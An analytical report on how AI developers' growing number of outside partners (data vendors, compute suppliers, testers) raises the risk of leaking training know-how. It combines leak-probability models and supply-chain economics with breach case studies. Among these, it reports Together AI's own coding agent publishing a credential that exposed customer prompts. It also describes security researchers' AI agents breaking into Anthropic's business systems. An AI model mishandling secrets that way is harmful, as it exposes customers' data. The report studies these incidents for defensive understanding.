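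RL environments also add people to each project. 凤凰网 describes a Mercor exercise called world-building, in which lawyers, consultants or bankers act out the work of a real team. They produce a hundred or more files about, for example, an invented mining company considering a move into data centers. A second team then uses the files to write tasks that the model fails. One team was called "management consulting world No. 133", so the workers guessed that the project involved hundreds or perhaps thousands of people.

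The work also attracts new kinds of firms. Yunzhong He of Scale AI distinguishes three groups: older crowd-work firms such as his own, recruitment companies such as Mercor and Handshake, and newer companies that generate data artificially. He also mentions robotics companies that have started selling the data they collected for their own models, and brokers such as someone in Hollywood with a large stock of copyrighted material. Humanlaya, a Chinese vendor, looks for bankrupt companies that once had about 100 employees so that it can buy their emails and chat records and rebuild their offices as simulations. A developer may buy from only a few of these firms, so the industry can grow without each developer having more partners.

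Anthropic has added computing suppliers partly because computing is scarce and partly to avoid depending on any one of them. Its prospectus warns that its cloud suppliers also compete with it and could put their own needs first. Buying from several limits the damage if one of them does. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to different chips at different clouds. That software should make it easier to add another supplier, so the number may keep rising even if the shortage ends.

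Testing has grown because a developer's own assurances about a dangerous model persuade few people. Some laws will soon require independent audits too.

Some outsourcing has little to do with what a model needs. A data buyer who has long worked with leading Chinese developers told 虎嗅网 that companies approve large budgets for chips and data at the start of the year. When advanced chips are hard to get, the buyer said, spending the data budget at least can't make the results worse. The buyer added that using outside vendors is a convenient way for developers to distance themselves from work with doubtful copyright or privacy status. In a year of tighter budgets, the number of partners could fall quickly even if developers didn't change how they build models.

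### Subcontractors below the first contract

A developer may sign one contract and still have its work done by a long chain of firms. 虎嗅网 traced such a chain in November 2026, drawing on earlier reporting by another Chinese outlet. A leading model developer in Beijing ordered 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming, with a budget of 50 yuan for each. The work then moved down the chain:

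1. The main contractor kept about 40 percent and passed the work on at 30 yuan an item.
2. Subcontractors in regional data parks, in cities such as Datong and Baoding, kept at least half of that and passed it on at 12 to 15 yuan.
3. Campus agents and organizers of part-time chat groups divided it among university students, who received 1.5 to 3 yuan.

The students therefore got 3 to 6 percent of the original price for work that was supposed to require professional knowledge. The developer could check only 3 to 5 percent of the work it received. Contractors polished the first 5 percent or so and used scripts to generate the rest.

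This order is evidence both for and against partner proliferation. The developer's purchasing records would show one partner, but the specification may have passed through dozens of people the developer had never heard of. However, if scripts produced 95 percent of the items, far fewer students worked on the order than its size suggests, and nobody needed to understand the instructions very well. The account is also secondhand and covers a single order from an unnamed buyer. 虎嗅网 describes this system as left over from labeling for self-driving cars and says it has broken down under harder work, so the chains may well shorten as developers ask for better data.

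American vendors also use intermediaries, though the known examples are less extreme. Katya, the writer who worked on grading criteria for Mercor, first answered an advertisement from another company, Crossing Hurdles. Such a recruiter probably learns which skills a vendor wants but has no reason to see the tasks.

### Work that moves in-house or to machines

Developers can do more of the work themselves. A data vendor told 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, rarely buys outside data. MiniMax, another developer, had only recently started setting up a purchasing process, while ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all increased their outside purchases in 2026. People familiar with DeepSeek say nine in ten of its researchers work on data, yet it has also created a post for a data buyer. If the vendor is right about Moonshot, a developer can compete near the frontier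 with few data partners. Avoiding them in every field would still be difficult, because no company employs specialists in hundreds of occupations.

虎嗅网 reports that many Chinese teams also had little reason to pay experts because distilling stronger models got them 80 to 90 percent of those models' performance. They turned to vendors this year partly because American developers tightened access to the models. Restricting access to prevent copying can therefore lead copiers to rely more on partners.

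Taking work in-house does not always reduce the number of outsiders. Anthropic has started a program called Anthropic Direct to set up its own data centers and depend less on its competitors, but it will have more landlords as a result. According to Forlini, other companies will secure the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease computing from them for $125.2 billion over five years. Mercor similarly offers to let clients keep their data on their own platforms and work with its experts directly, which limits what Mercor's managers can see but does not remove any of the experts.

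Vendors can also replace large crowds with smaller permanent staffs. 虎嗅网 says Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time, compared with the 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers reported on its Stagecraft project alone. According to Yunzhong He, permanent staff do better work, but a vendor can't expand or redirect them as quickly as a crowd. Permanent staff also stay long enough to learn more about each client.

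Automation reduces the work per model more directly. A developer that buys 100,000 items can rewrite them into perhaps 300,000. In a test of professional tasks designed by Mercor, AI graders using experts' criteria agreed with human reviewers 89 percent of the time, so much of the grading no longer needs people. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, but those salaries don't include contractors, and payments to contractors were still growing through the first half of 2026. So far automation seems to have made each expert's work yield more without reducing demand for experts.

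Mercor doesn't expect that demand to fall either. It has told investors that model developers' share of its revenue will fall from 91 percent to less than a third by 2030, but it also forecasts total revenue of nearly $69 billion. Even a quarter of that would be about 15 times the annual rate at which developers were paying it in the first half of 2026. The forecast is a sales pitch and may prove badly wrong.

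AI agents that do research could eventually change this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to win by "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. A developer's own staff do most of this research, so agents will probably replace their work before they replace the work of outside experts such as pharmacists. Among partners' products, RL environments are the most likely exception because they are mostly software, which agents already write well.

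Outside testing may grow for the same reason. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also accepts embedded evaluators. A developer that automates its research could end up using fewer outside data workers but hosting more outside testers.

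## How the number of partners changes the chance of a leak

Adding partners gives a method more places to leak from, but the risk does not simply rise in step with their number. Suppose that every partner knows the same secret, that each has the same chance of leaking it in a given year, and that a leak at one partner has no effect on the others. The developer's secret is safe only if all of them keep it. If each has a 1 percent chance of leaking, one partner keeps the secret with a probability of 99 percent, two partners with 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, and so on. For *n* partners with a yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one leak is:

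1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Partners, each with a 1% chance | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of leaks a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 86.6% | 2 |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance for any type of partner, but they show that each new partner adds less risk than the one before. An eleventh partner adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a leak, while a 201st adds only 0.13, because with 200 partners the secret will probably leak anyway. A developer that keeps producing new secrets has more reason to worry about adding partners, since the average number of leaks keeps rising in proportion to the number of partners.

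How long partners hold a method affects the risk in the same way as how many partners there are. Fifty partners who hold a method for six months pose about the same risk as 25 who hold it for a year, roughly 22 percent. Halving each partner's chance of leaking also lowers the risk for 50 partners over a year from about 39 percent to about 22 percent. A developer can therefore double its partners from 50 to 100 and keep the overall risk at about 39 percent if telling each one less halves that partner's chance of leaking.

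### Unequal partners

Partners differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose one of 50 partners has a 10 percent chance of leaking and the other 49 have a 0.1 percent chance each. The chance of at least one leak is then 14.3 percent, most of it due to a single firm. Dropping 25 of the safer partners would reduce the risk only to 12.1 percent. Keeping all 50 and making the weak one as safe as the others would reduce it to 4.9 percent.

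A developer that wants fewer leaks should start with the partner most likely to leak, if it can tell which one that is. When it estimates the chance of a leak, it should count only the partners that learned the secret.

### Shared weaknesses

Leaks at different partners are not independent if the partners use the same software or have the same owner. Attackers got into Mercor through a flaw in a third-party program, and such a flaw could expose any other vendor that uses the program. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), a paper on combining methods of encryption, cites research by Knight and Leveson that found high rates of such failures in software. It also mentions the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that affects all of them.

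Suppose half of each partner's 1 percent risk comes from a program that all 50 partners use. The chance of at least one leak in a year falls from 39.5 to 22.6 percent because some leaks happen together. But each year there is also a 0.5 percent chance that all 50 partners leak at once, which would almost never happen if their risks were independent. The developer is better off with leaks that coincide if every partner holds the same secret, but if each holds a different one, a single event could reveal them all.

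There is little data on how often this happens. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites earlier work by Böhme and Kataria, who found that cyber incidents at different firms are either positively correlated or unrelated. Its own example assumes plausible correlations between cloud providers because records of past outages are scarce. AI could make the problem worse. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that programs from different organizations may become more alike if the same few AI systems write most of them. But it adds that companies already share a lot of code and that people could instruct AI systems to vary their work.

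### Secrets in several parts

A developer can also divide a secret so that a rival needs several parts of it. If three partners hold one part each, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that all three leak that year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. Dividing a secret this way is a form of compartmentalization, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat as the central principle of protecting insights, partly because it reduces the number of people with complete knowledge.

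Much of this protection disappears if the three partners share a weakness. Suppose that 1 percentage point of each partner's 10 percent risk comes from an event that hits all three. The chance of losing the whole secret is then about 1.1 percent, roughly ten times what it was before. If the shared event accounts for 5 points, the chance rises to about 5 percent.

Adding partners weakens the protection too. If five partners hold each part, the chance that a given part leaks rises from 10 to 41 percent, and the chance that all three parts leak rises to 6.9 percent. The risk also grows over time, because the parts don't have to leak in the same year. Over three years, the chance of losing all three is 2 percent even with one holder for each part. Some secrets can't be divided. An idea short enough to explain in a phone call, like the attention mechanism, is hard to split into parts that are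 useless on their own.

### Estimates from exposed secrets

Real secrets might provide a better figure than an illustrative 1 percent. The best-known attempt to estimate one is about conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that the thousands of people needed to fake the moon landings could not have kept quiet for long. In his model, everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance of exposing it each year, deliberately or by accident, and a single exposure ends the secret. The risk therefore grows with the number of people and with time. For *N* people, a yearly chance *p* for each person and *t* years, the chance of exposure *L* is:

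*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here φ is the chance of at least one leak in a year, given by the formula at the beginning of this section. Grimes uses it as a rate, the average number of exposures per year, so the rate can never exceed one, however many people know the secret. This makes little difference when the yearly risk is small. But for 200 partners at 1 percent each, Grimes's formula gives a 58 percent chance of exposure in the first year instead of 86.6 percent. The limit on the rate also means that the time to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure cannot fall much below three years for a group of any size. Grimes's results give 3.68 years for a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants and 3.17 years for a suppressed cancer cure with 714,000.

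Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | People | Years | Estimated yearly chance per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, a surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
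| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He used the lowest rate in his calculations to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 percent chance of exposure. At the FBI rate, the same formula gives a limit of 42 people.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Grimes had applied a formula for a constant number of people to groups that shrank as members died. For one group of 5,000, the chance that the secret had already come out rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then began to fall. That is impossible, because a secret can't become secret again. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared it to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced *t*φ with the sum of the yearly rates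 over time, written as an integral:

*L* = 1 − e^(−∫φ(*t*)d*t*)

The correction did not change Grimes's main results, because they assumed a constant number of people. The corrected version is the relevant one for AI developers, whose partners come and go. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied it to a growing group. If only public health bodies were hiding a COVID hoax, exposure would become 95 percent likely after 740 weeks. If researchers were also involved, and their number grew with the number of published papers, exposure would become that likely after 97 weeks. But Grimes reused his old estimate of *p*, so the 2021 paper contains no new evidence on how often people reveal secrets.

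### Why the estimates are unreliable

The most serious objection to the estimates is that they are based on three secrets that all came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so nobody knows what proportion fail. If there were ten programs like PRISM, each with 30,000 people, and only one became public within six years, Grimes's formula would give a rate of about 0.6 in a million, a seventh of his figure.

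Grimes also biased the result in the opposite direction by counting every NSA employee as a participant in PRISM, although he acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew about it. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests that the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, the estimated rate would be 100 times higher. Grimes argued that his generous head counts probably outweigh any bias from using only exposed secrets. That may be true, but he had no data to check it.

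The cases also differ from one another. Hagen notes that the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took enormous personal risks to reveal PRISM. Hagen also quotes the philosopher M Dentith, who objects that the people who exposed the three scandals had not taken part in them, but partly defends Grimes because all three worked for the institutions concerned. Even so, the number of people who might discover a secret depends on how an institution handles it, and may have little to do with the size of its staff.

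AI partners differ from these cases in other ways. Whistleblowers exposed the scandals because they thought the public should know, a motive that hardly applies to a scoring guide for bookkeeping. A data worker is more likely to reuse a method in the next job or mention it to a friend than expose it. Grimes's rates also exclude exposure by outsiders, including break-ins. He counted a secret as lost only when the public learned of it, but a developer loses its advantage if a single rival finds out.

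Even if his rates did apply, they would not show whether 1 percent is a reasonable figure for a partner, because they differ so widely. A firm would reach 1 percent with 41 informed employees at the FBI rate, but would need about 2,460 at the PRISM rate.

### Suppliers with a reason to leak

In these models, leaks happen at random. Economists who study supply chains instead ask when a supplier would choose to pass on a client's information, and how the client would respond. *Information Leakage in Supply Chains*, by Kong, Rajagopalan and Zhang, describes the case of Newbury Comics, a small American chain that was good at spotting records before they became hits. Newbury gave its sales figures to SoundScan, a company that tracked music sales. SoundScan passed them to a firm that managed stock for Walmart and other large stores. Newbury realized it was losing its advantage and stopped sharing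 its figures.

Lode Li's *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* (2002) explains why a retailer might withhold its demand forecast from a manufacturer. In Li's model, several competing retailers buy from one manufacturer, and each decides whether to share its own forecast before receiving it. Sharing harms a retailer in two ways. The manufacturer charges more when it expects strong demand, which Li calls the direct effect. Competing retailers also learn from the forecast and change their orders, which is the leakage effect. The manufacturer would like to have every forecast, but no retailer volunteers one.

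The direct effect appears in the wholesale price *w* that the manufacturer sets:

*w* = *a*/2 + (sum of the shared forecasts) / (2(*k* + *s*))

In this formula, *a* is the normal level of demand, *k* is the number of retailers that share forecasts, and each forecast predicts how far demand will be above or below normal. *s* is the forecast error relative to the natural variation in demand. If one retailer shares a forecast of 8 units above normal and *s* is 1, it pays 2 more per unit.

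The manufacturer can offer to pay for the forecasts. Kong and colleagues report that with *n* retailers, this deal can leave the manufacturer and all the retailers better off if *s* is no greater than (*n* − 2)(*n* + 1)/2. For two retailers the limit is zero, so the deal works only if their forecasts are perfect. For ten retailers the limit is 44, so even very poor forecasts are worth buying, though consumers lose in either case.

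Although leakage can discourage sharing, Li found that it encourages retailers to reveal their costs, presumably because competitors order less when they learn that a rival can sell cheaply. An AI developer might similarly be happy for rivals to know how much computing power it has reserved, if they would then decide not to compete.

A confidentiality agreement can stop a supplier from passing on a forecast directly. It is much less effective against what Kong and colleagues call indirect leakage, where a third party infers the information from the supplier's public behavior. In Li's setting, the wholesale price is a clue to the forecasts. A data vendor that suddenly advertised for hundreds of soil scientists would give a similar clue about its client without breaking any agreement.

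### Orders that hide what a client knows

Anand and Goyal's *Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain* (2009) shows that a leaky supplier can cost a client money even when the client reveals nothing. An established retailer knows whether demand will be high or low, but a newcomer does not. Both buy from the same supplier at a fixed price. The established retailer orders first, and the supplier can tell the newcomer the size of that order.

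The supplier always tells the newcomer how much the established retailer ordered. A large order signals high demand, which persuades the newcomer to order more. If the supplier kept quiet, the newcomer would conclude that the order had been small. The established retailer knows this, so it may order less than it would like to make demand look weak.

For example, suppose that each retailer's profit per unit, after paying the supplier, is 20 minus the total number of units both retailers sell when demand is high, and 10 minus that total when demand is low. If nobody tried to mislead anyone, the established retailer would order 10 units when demand is high and 5 when it is low, and the newcomer would order half as many. But if the established retailer ordered only 5 when demand is high, the newcomer would order 2.5, and the established retailer would make 5 × (20 − 7.5), or 62.5, instead of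 the 50 it makes by ordering 10.

The newcomer would anticipate this trick and stop believing that an order of 5 meant a bad year. To convince it, a retailer that really faces low demand has to cut its order by about a quarter, to about 3.8 units. A retailer that ordered so little in a good year would earn only 50, so it would gain nothing from the trick.

If the gap between good and bad years is large enough (at least three to one in these units), the trick isn't profitable and the retailer orders what it wants. If the gap is small, the retailer orders the same amount every year, so its order reveals nothing. Anand and Goyal found that distorted orders can lose a firm so much that it would rather not know the demand, even if the information were free. A later *Comment on “Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain”* found errors in their analysis of the case in which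 the order never changes. That case cannot occur under the test they used to rule out implausible outcomes, but other standard tests allow it and lead to much the same conclusions as the original paper.

Whether a supplier leaks also depends on how it gets paid. *Supply Chain Contracts That Prevent Information Leakage* (Chen and Özer, 2019) studies retailers that must order stock before they know how much they will sell. A contract that only sets a price cannot stop the supplier from leaking, because the supplier benefits from larger orders while the retailers bear the cost of unsold goods. A contract that makes the supplier buy back unsold goods can remove that incentive.

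These models are about forecasts and orders. *Outsourcing, information leakage, and consulting firms* (2007) is closer to AI because its contractors learn a client's technology and can spread it to competitors. In its model, if contractors have no control over what they know, the most advanced firms never outsource and the least advanced always do. The working-paper version adds that if contractors have full control, every firm outsources and nobody trades in secrets. The leading American AI developers outsource a great deal, so they don't behave like the advanced firms in the first case. They may trust their vendors to control the information, or need outside experts so badly that they accept the leaks.

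The economic models also show why treating *p* as fixed is unrealistic. A developer that distrusts a shared vendor can send vaguer instructions or add tasks it doesn't need. This would lower the chance of a useful leak, but it would also result in worse data and wasted work, even in years when nothing leaked.

### What nobody has measured

These models support only conditional claims about AI. If each new partner learns as much as the existing ones and is no more careful, more partners will mean more leaks. To estimate the increase, a developer would need to know how many partners hold a particular method, which is far fewer than its total number of partners. It would also need to know the yearly chance of a leak for each type of partner, how much of that risk comes from weaknesses the partners share, and how many fragments a rival needs to reconstruct the method. Nobody has published any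 of these figures for a frontier developer.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for attackers of every level. These ratings can't substitute for a yearly rate, because attackers may not use a feasible route often.

Developers could estimate some of the figures from their own records, but even a record with no leaks would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a developer tracked 40 partners for three years and found no leaks. If the true risk were 2.5 percent per partner per year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of such a record. With that same risk per partner, a developer with 50 partners would have a 72 percent chance of at least one leak in a year. The calculation assumes that the developer would notice every leak, but a rival that secretly received a training method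 would have no reason to announce it.

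## Break-ins and accidents at partners

Publicly known cases show how a developer's material leaves a partner and how rarely the partner notices on its own, but they don't give these missing figures. The most serious case began in March 2026 with a free piece of software that thousands of companies used, including Mercor.

### The Mercor breach

LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. On March 24, someone who had taken over a maintainer's account published two altered versions of it, which copied login credentials from the systems that installed them. Mercor, a data vendor for AI developers, was among the victims. LiteLLM's account, as summarized by TechInformed, traces the attack to a probable weakness in Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its code. A developer vetting Mercor would have been very unlikely to check a scanner used on one of Mercor's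 software libraries.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between March 24 and 30 and downloaded data. Mercor says it detected and blocked the intruder quickly, but those dates mean the intruder could have had access for almost a week.

Mercor acknowledged the incident publicly around the beginning of April. In a statement in The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, it said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Fortune mentioned unconfirmed reports already circulating online that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. A hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility, according to OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in a database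 of AI incidents. The entry also lists AI training information among the exposed material, but an AI system wrote the summary, so it does not confirm either claim.

Among the customers, Meta paused its contracts, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) credits the news of the pause to WIRED, which also reported that it was unclear whether the material would help a competitor.

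On June 25, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation. It said that "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information and that no employee had. It also said that the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers run their projects on their own platforms. That explanation is plausible, since an intruder couldn't copy files from Mercor that it never held. But it doesn't cover every customer, and Mercor had every reason to reassure them. Mercor gave each customer separate findings, so the developers may know much more than the public does.

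| | Confirmed | Claimed or suspected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data | An intruder downloaded it; Mercor puts the number of people affected at a small fraction of its experts | A class action affects more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web |
| Developers' know-how | Some effect on customer information, which Mercor calls very limited | Customers' datasets, project details and training methods |
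| Use of the material | None | Halborn, a security company, says it helped outsiders reach an Anthropic model |

Both figures for personal data may be right, because 40,000 people would be less than 1 percent of Mercor's experts. There is no equally specific figure for know-how.

The last row of the table concerns Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Halborn (2026) reports that unauthorized users gained access to it after working out Anthropic's naming conventions from the breached data. This explanation is unconfirmed, but if it is true, this is the only known practical use of anything taken from Mercor. The users would have been able to query the model but would not have learned how to build one. Halborn also suggests that someone who knows how OpenAI collects training data could find it easier to slip harmful examples into that data, a danger that doesn't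 involve competitors.

The breach doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor's business. By June, according to Mercor, all the frontier labs had increased their work with it. If Meta is among them, its pause is over. Sacra's estimates of Mercor's revenue also kept rising through October. The developers may have concluded that they had lost little. Or they may have found Mercor's experts too hard to replace, in which case we can't infer from their return how much the intruder took.

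### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Mercor found its intruder within days. Dragos, an industrial security company, found three firms that had not noticed their intruders, in one case for about four months. All three are inference providers, which run AI models on their own machines and answer requests from other companies' customers.

Moore (2026) reported the experiment for Dragos in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained bait, such as a web address, a password or a key to an Amazon cloud account. The accounts were real but empty, and Dragos recorded every attempt to use them. Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, so any use of it showed where the leak had occurred (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). The team marked some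 prompts for zero data retention, a setting under which the provider is not supposed to store them.

The prompts often passed through several companies on their way to a model. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found an unidentified system on several hundred of them. Customers on those routes were sharing their text with companies they had probably never heard of.

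**Break-ins.** In the largest theft, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about 200 keys, or one for every 10,000 prompts in the whole experiment. Some of the keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived, in which case a promise not to store requests would be no protection. The attackers tried some keys within hours, and they were still using a different key three weeks after Dragos planted it on October 21. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

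**Resellers.** Some sellers on an open marketplace offered models at the lowest price, then kept the prompts that customers sent them, which required no break-in. One person in France, apparently on a home internet connection, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand.

**A model developer.** Dragos planted web addresses in prompts sent to the models of a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name. The lab opened the addresses in more than half of the prompts, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero data retention. Automatic security checks could explain much of this, but not why someone posted one address in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it. Within two minutes, people had opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the address, so whoever posted it must have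 had a stored copy of the prompt.

In a notice described in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax later attributed similar behavior to a security monitor that extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has since switched off the monitor on the routes where it confirmed the problem, and says it found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties.

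One provider, Together AI, leaked customers' prompts through a new kind of accident, a mistake by its own AI coding agent. The company had collected samples of the prompts for testing and stored them privately. The agent then put a credential for that store into a public code repository, according to *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). Someone used the credential to download the samples, which included five secrets planted by security researchers. Most of the samples dated from four days in June and July, but Together AI did not publish its *Security event* (2026) until late November.

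OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) was the most visible response. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to a pool of inference providers, removed three of them. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (the connections through which providers offer particular models), in some cases only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It did not name the three providers, and they may not be the three that Dragos found.

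The experiment tested how AI services handle secrets, not whether training methods leak. It still has some bearing on know-how, because people paste their work into AI tools. The contractors who lost work on OpenAI's models for using an AI to do it had probably given that AI OpenAI's instructions. If they used a cheap reseller, the instructions may have reached a stranger the way Dragos's passwords did. A frontier developer's own researchers are less exposed, since they can use models their company runs itself.

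The results also don't give a leak rate for partners. Dragos chose the services, and a single break-in can account for hundreds of stolen secrets, so the number of thefts per prompt means little. The bait detected intruders only if they used the keys, so an intruder who just read the prompts would have gone unnoticed.

### Scale AI's open documents

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, a data vendor, kept instructions for its clients' projects in online documents that anyone with the link could read and, in some cases, edit. Confidential Google manuals among them described faults in Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, such as difficulty with complex questions, and how contractors should correct them. Files for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included 700 prompts for improving its model's conversation on subjects from plumbing to a zombie apocalypse. Scale said it would investigate,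 and it stopped its users from sharing documents publicly.

Unlike the Mercor case, this one clearly exposed know-how. The manuals described what Google thought was wrong with its product and how it was trying to fix it. But they were not very advanced, and some had lost most of their value by the time the story appeared. Google had dropped the Bard name more than a year earlier and had released several newer models since. A rival who found the same links in 2023 would have learned much more from them.

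Surge AI and Handshake also left working files open to anyone with the link. Three competing vendors probably made the same mistake because sharing a link is much easier than setting up accounts for thousands of freelancers who need briefing, many for only a few weeks. This also means that the risk grows with the number of freelancers, even if all of them are honest.

### Anthropic's business systems

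At Mercor and Scale AI, the partner held the developer's material, but an outside supplier can also provide a way into the developer's own systems. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic said the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of the company's bug-bounty program, which pays researchers who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

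The internal messages matter most for know-how. A training recipe that a researcher has pasted into a chat is neither a weight file nor source code, so Anthropic's assurance doesn't settle whether the agents could have read one. Much depends on whose messages they reached. A sales team's chat would contain few methods, and business systems are less likely to hold them than research systems. A rival would learn nothing about training from the salary records, but could use them to decide whom to recruit and how much to offer.

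### Who found each leak and who gained

| Case | What was exposed | How it came to light | Rival known to have gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Personal data; an unknown but reportedly small amount of customer information | Mercor investigated after the attack on LiteLLM | None |
| Scale AI, reported June 2025 | Instructions and prompts for Google, Meta and xAI projects | Reporters opened the links | None |
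| Anthropic, October 2026 | Some customers' details; salary records and internal messages, according to Cathedral | Researchers who had got in announced it | None |
| Three inference providers, July to November 2026 | Customers' prompts, including Dragos's bait | Attackers used planted keys | None |

Mercor was the only company to find its own problem, and a public alarm about LiteLLM helped it do so. Scale AI's manuals, which anyone could open, contained more confirmed information about training than has been confirmed from all the break-ins combined, so the cases that exposed the most know-how were not those with the most skilled intruders.

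The last column offers little support for the argument that these incidents helped competitors. The incidents support the claim that partners lose control of developers' material, but they don't show a rival training a better model with it. The unnamed Chinese lab comes closest, since it develops models and someone apparently had a stored copy of an outsider's prompt, but the lab learned nothing about training from the planted address.

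### Why known cases undercount leaks

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. None of the three inference providers knew about its breach until Dragos got in touch. Three cases are too few for a firm estimate of how often providers notice such breaches themselves. Even if they noticed 63 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance that three in a row went unnoticed. Dragos was also more likely to catch long-running thefts than those that a provider stopped within a day, so these cases may understate how often providers notice breaches.

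Stolen know-how is harder to trace than a stolen key. Dragos saw its keys being used because the thieves had to log in to accounts it controlled. A rival that obtained a scoring guide would use it on its own computers, where the developer couldn't see it. Even if the rival's next model improved at the same tasks, the developer couldn't rule out that the rival had found the method independently.

It is also hard to know whether a competitor has read a document that a vendor left open to anyone with the link. Reporters publish what they find, but a competitor would keep quiet. The vendor may not be able to tell afterward who read the file, especially if it never required readers to sign in.

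Some victims don't announce leaks they know about. OpenRouter notes that not all the affected providers have posted publicly. Mercor's letter to its workers is public partly because American states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have lost. Vendors have no comparable general duty to tell the public that they have lost a client's training methods, and both vendor and client may prefer silence. Public reports are therefore likely to be mostly about personal data, even when an intruder has also taken training methods.

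The LiteLLM attack gives some idea of how much could be missing. Mercor put the number of affected companies in the thousands, and Halborn points out that others may not have realized that intruders had their credentials. Few of those companies work for AI developers, but any that do could have exposed a client's material without either side knowing.

The public record probably misses some leaks, but it also makes others look more valuable to a rival than they were. Hackers who want a ransom exaggerate what they have taken, and security companies attract customers by finding alarming problems. News reports then repeat phrases such as "training secrets" before anyone has checked the files.

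## Suppliers and workers who also serve rivals

A data vendor can pass on a client's know-how without a security lapse, by applying what it learned from that client to its next job. The large vendors work for several competing developers at once. Wikipedia's article *Surge AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as customers of the company, which had 110 employees in 2025. With a staff that small, some employees have probably seen instructions from more than one developer. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, presents this breadth as a selling point. He says Mercor's first big project was deep research, a type of AI agent that searches the web and writes reports, and that Mercor then expanded its work with all the frontier developers and became their main supplier of data for agents.

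### How one client's lessons reach the next

Developers order training data in rounds. Dagher (2026) explains in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that they run experiments with what a vendor delivers, find out what the model still can't do and come back for more. They may ask for new simulated workplaces, better grading or different experts. Dagher thinks years of these exchanges have concentrated know-how in a few vendors, and he cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75 percent of the market. He wants the US government to restrict the vendors' sales to China, so he has a reason to stress how much they know.

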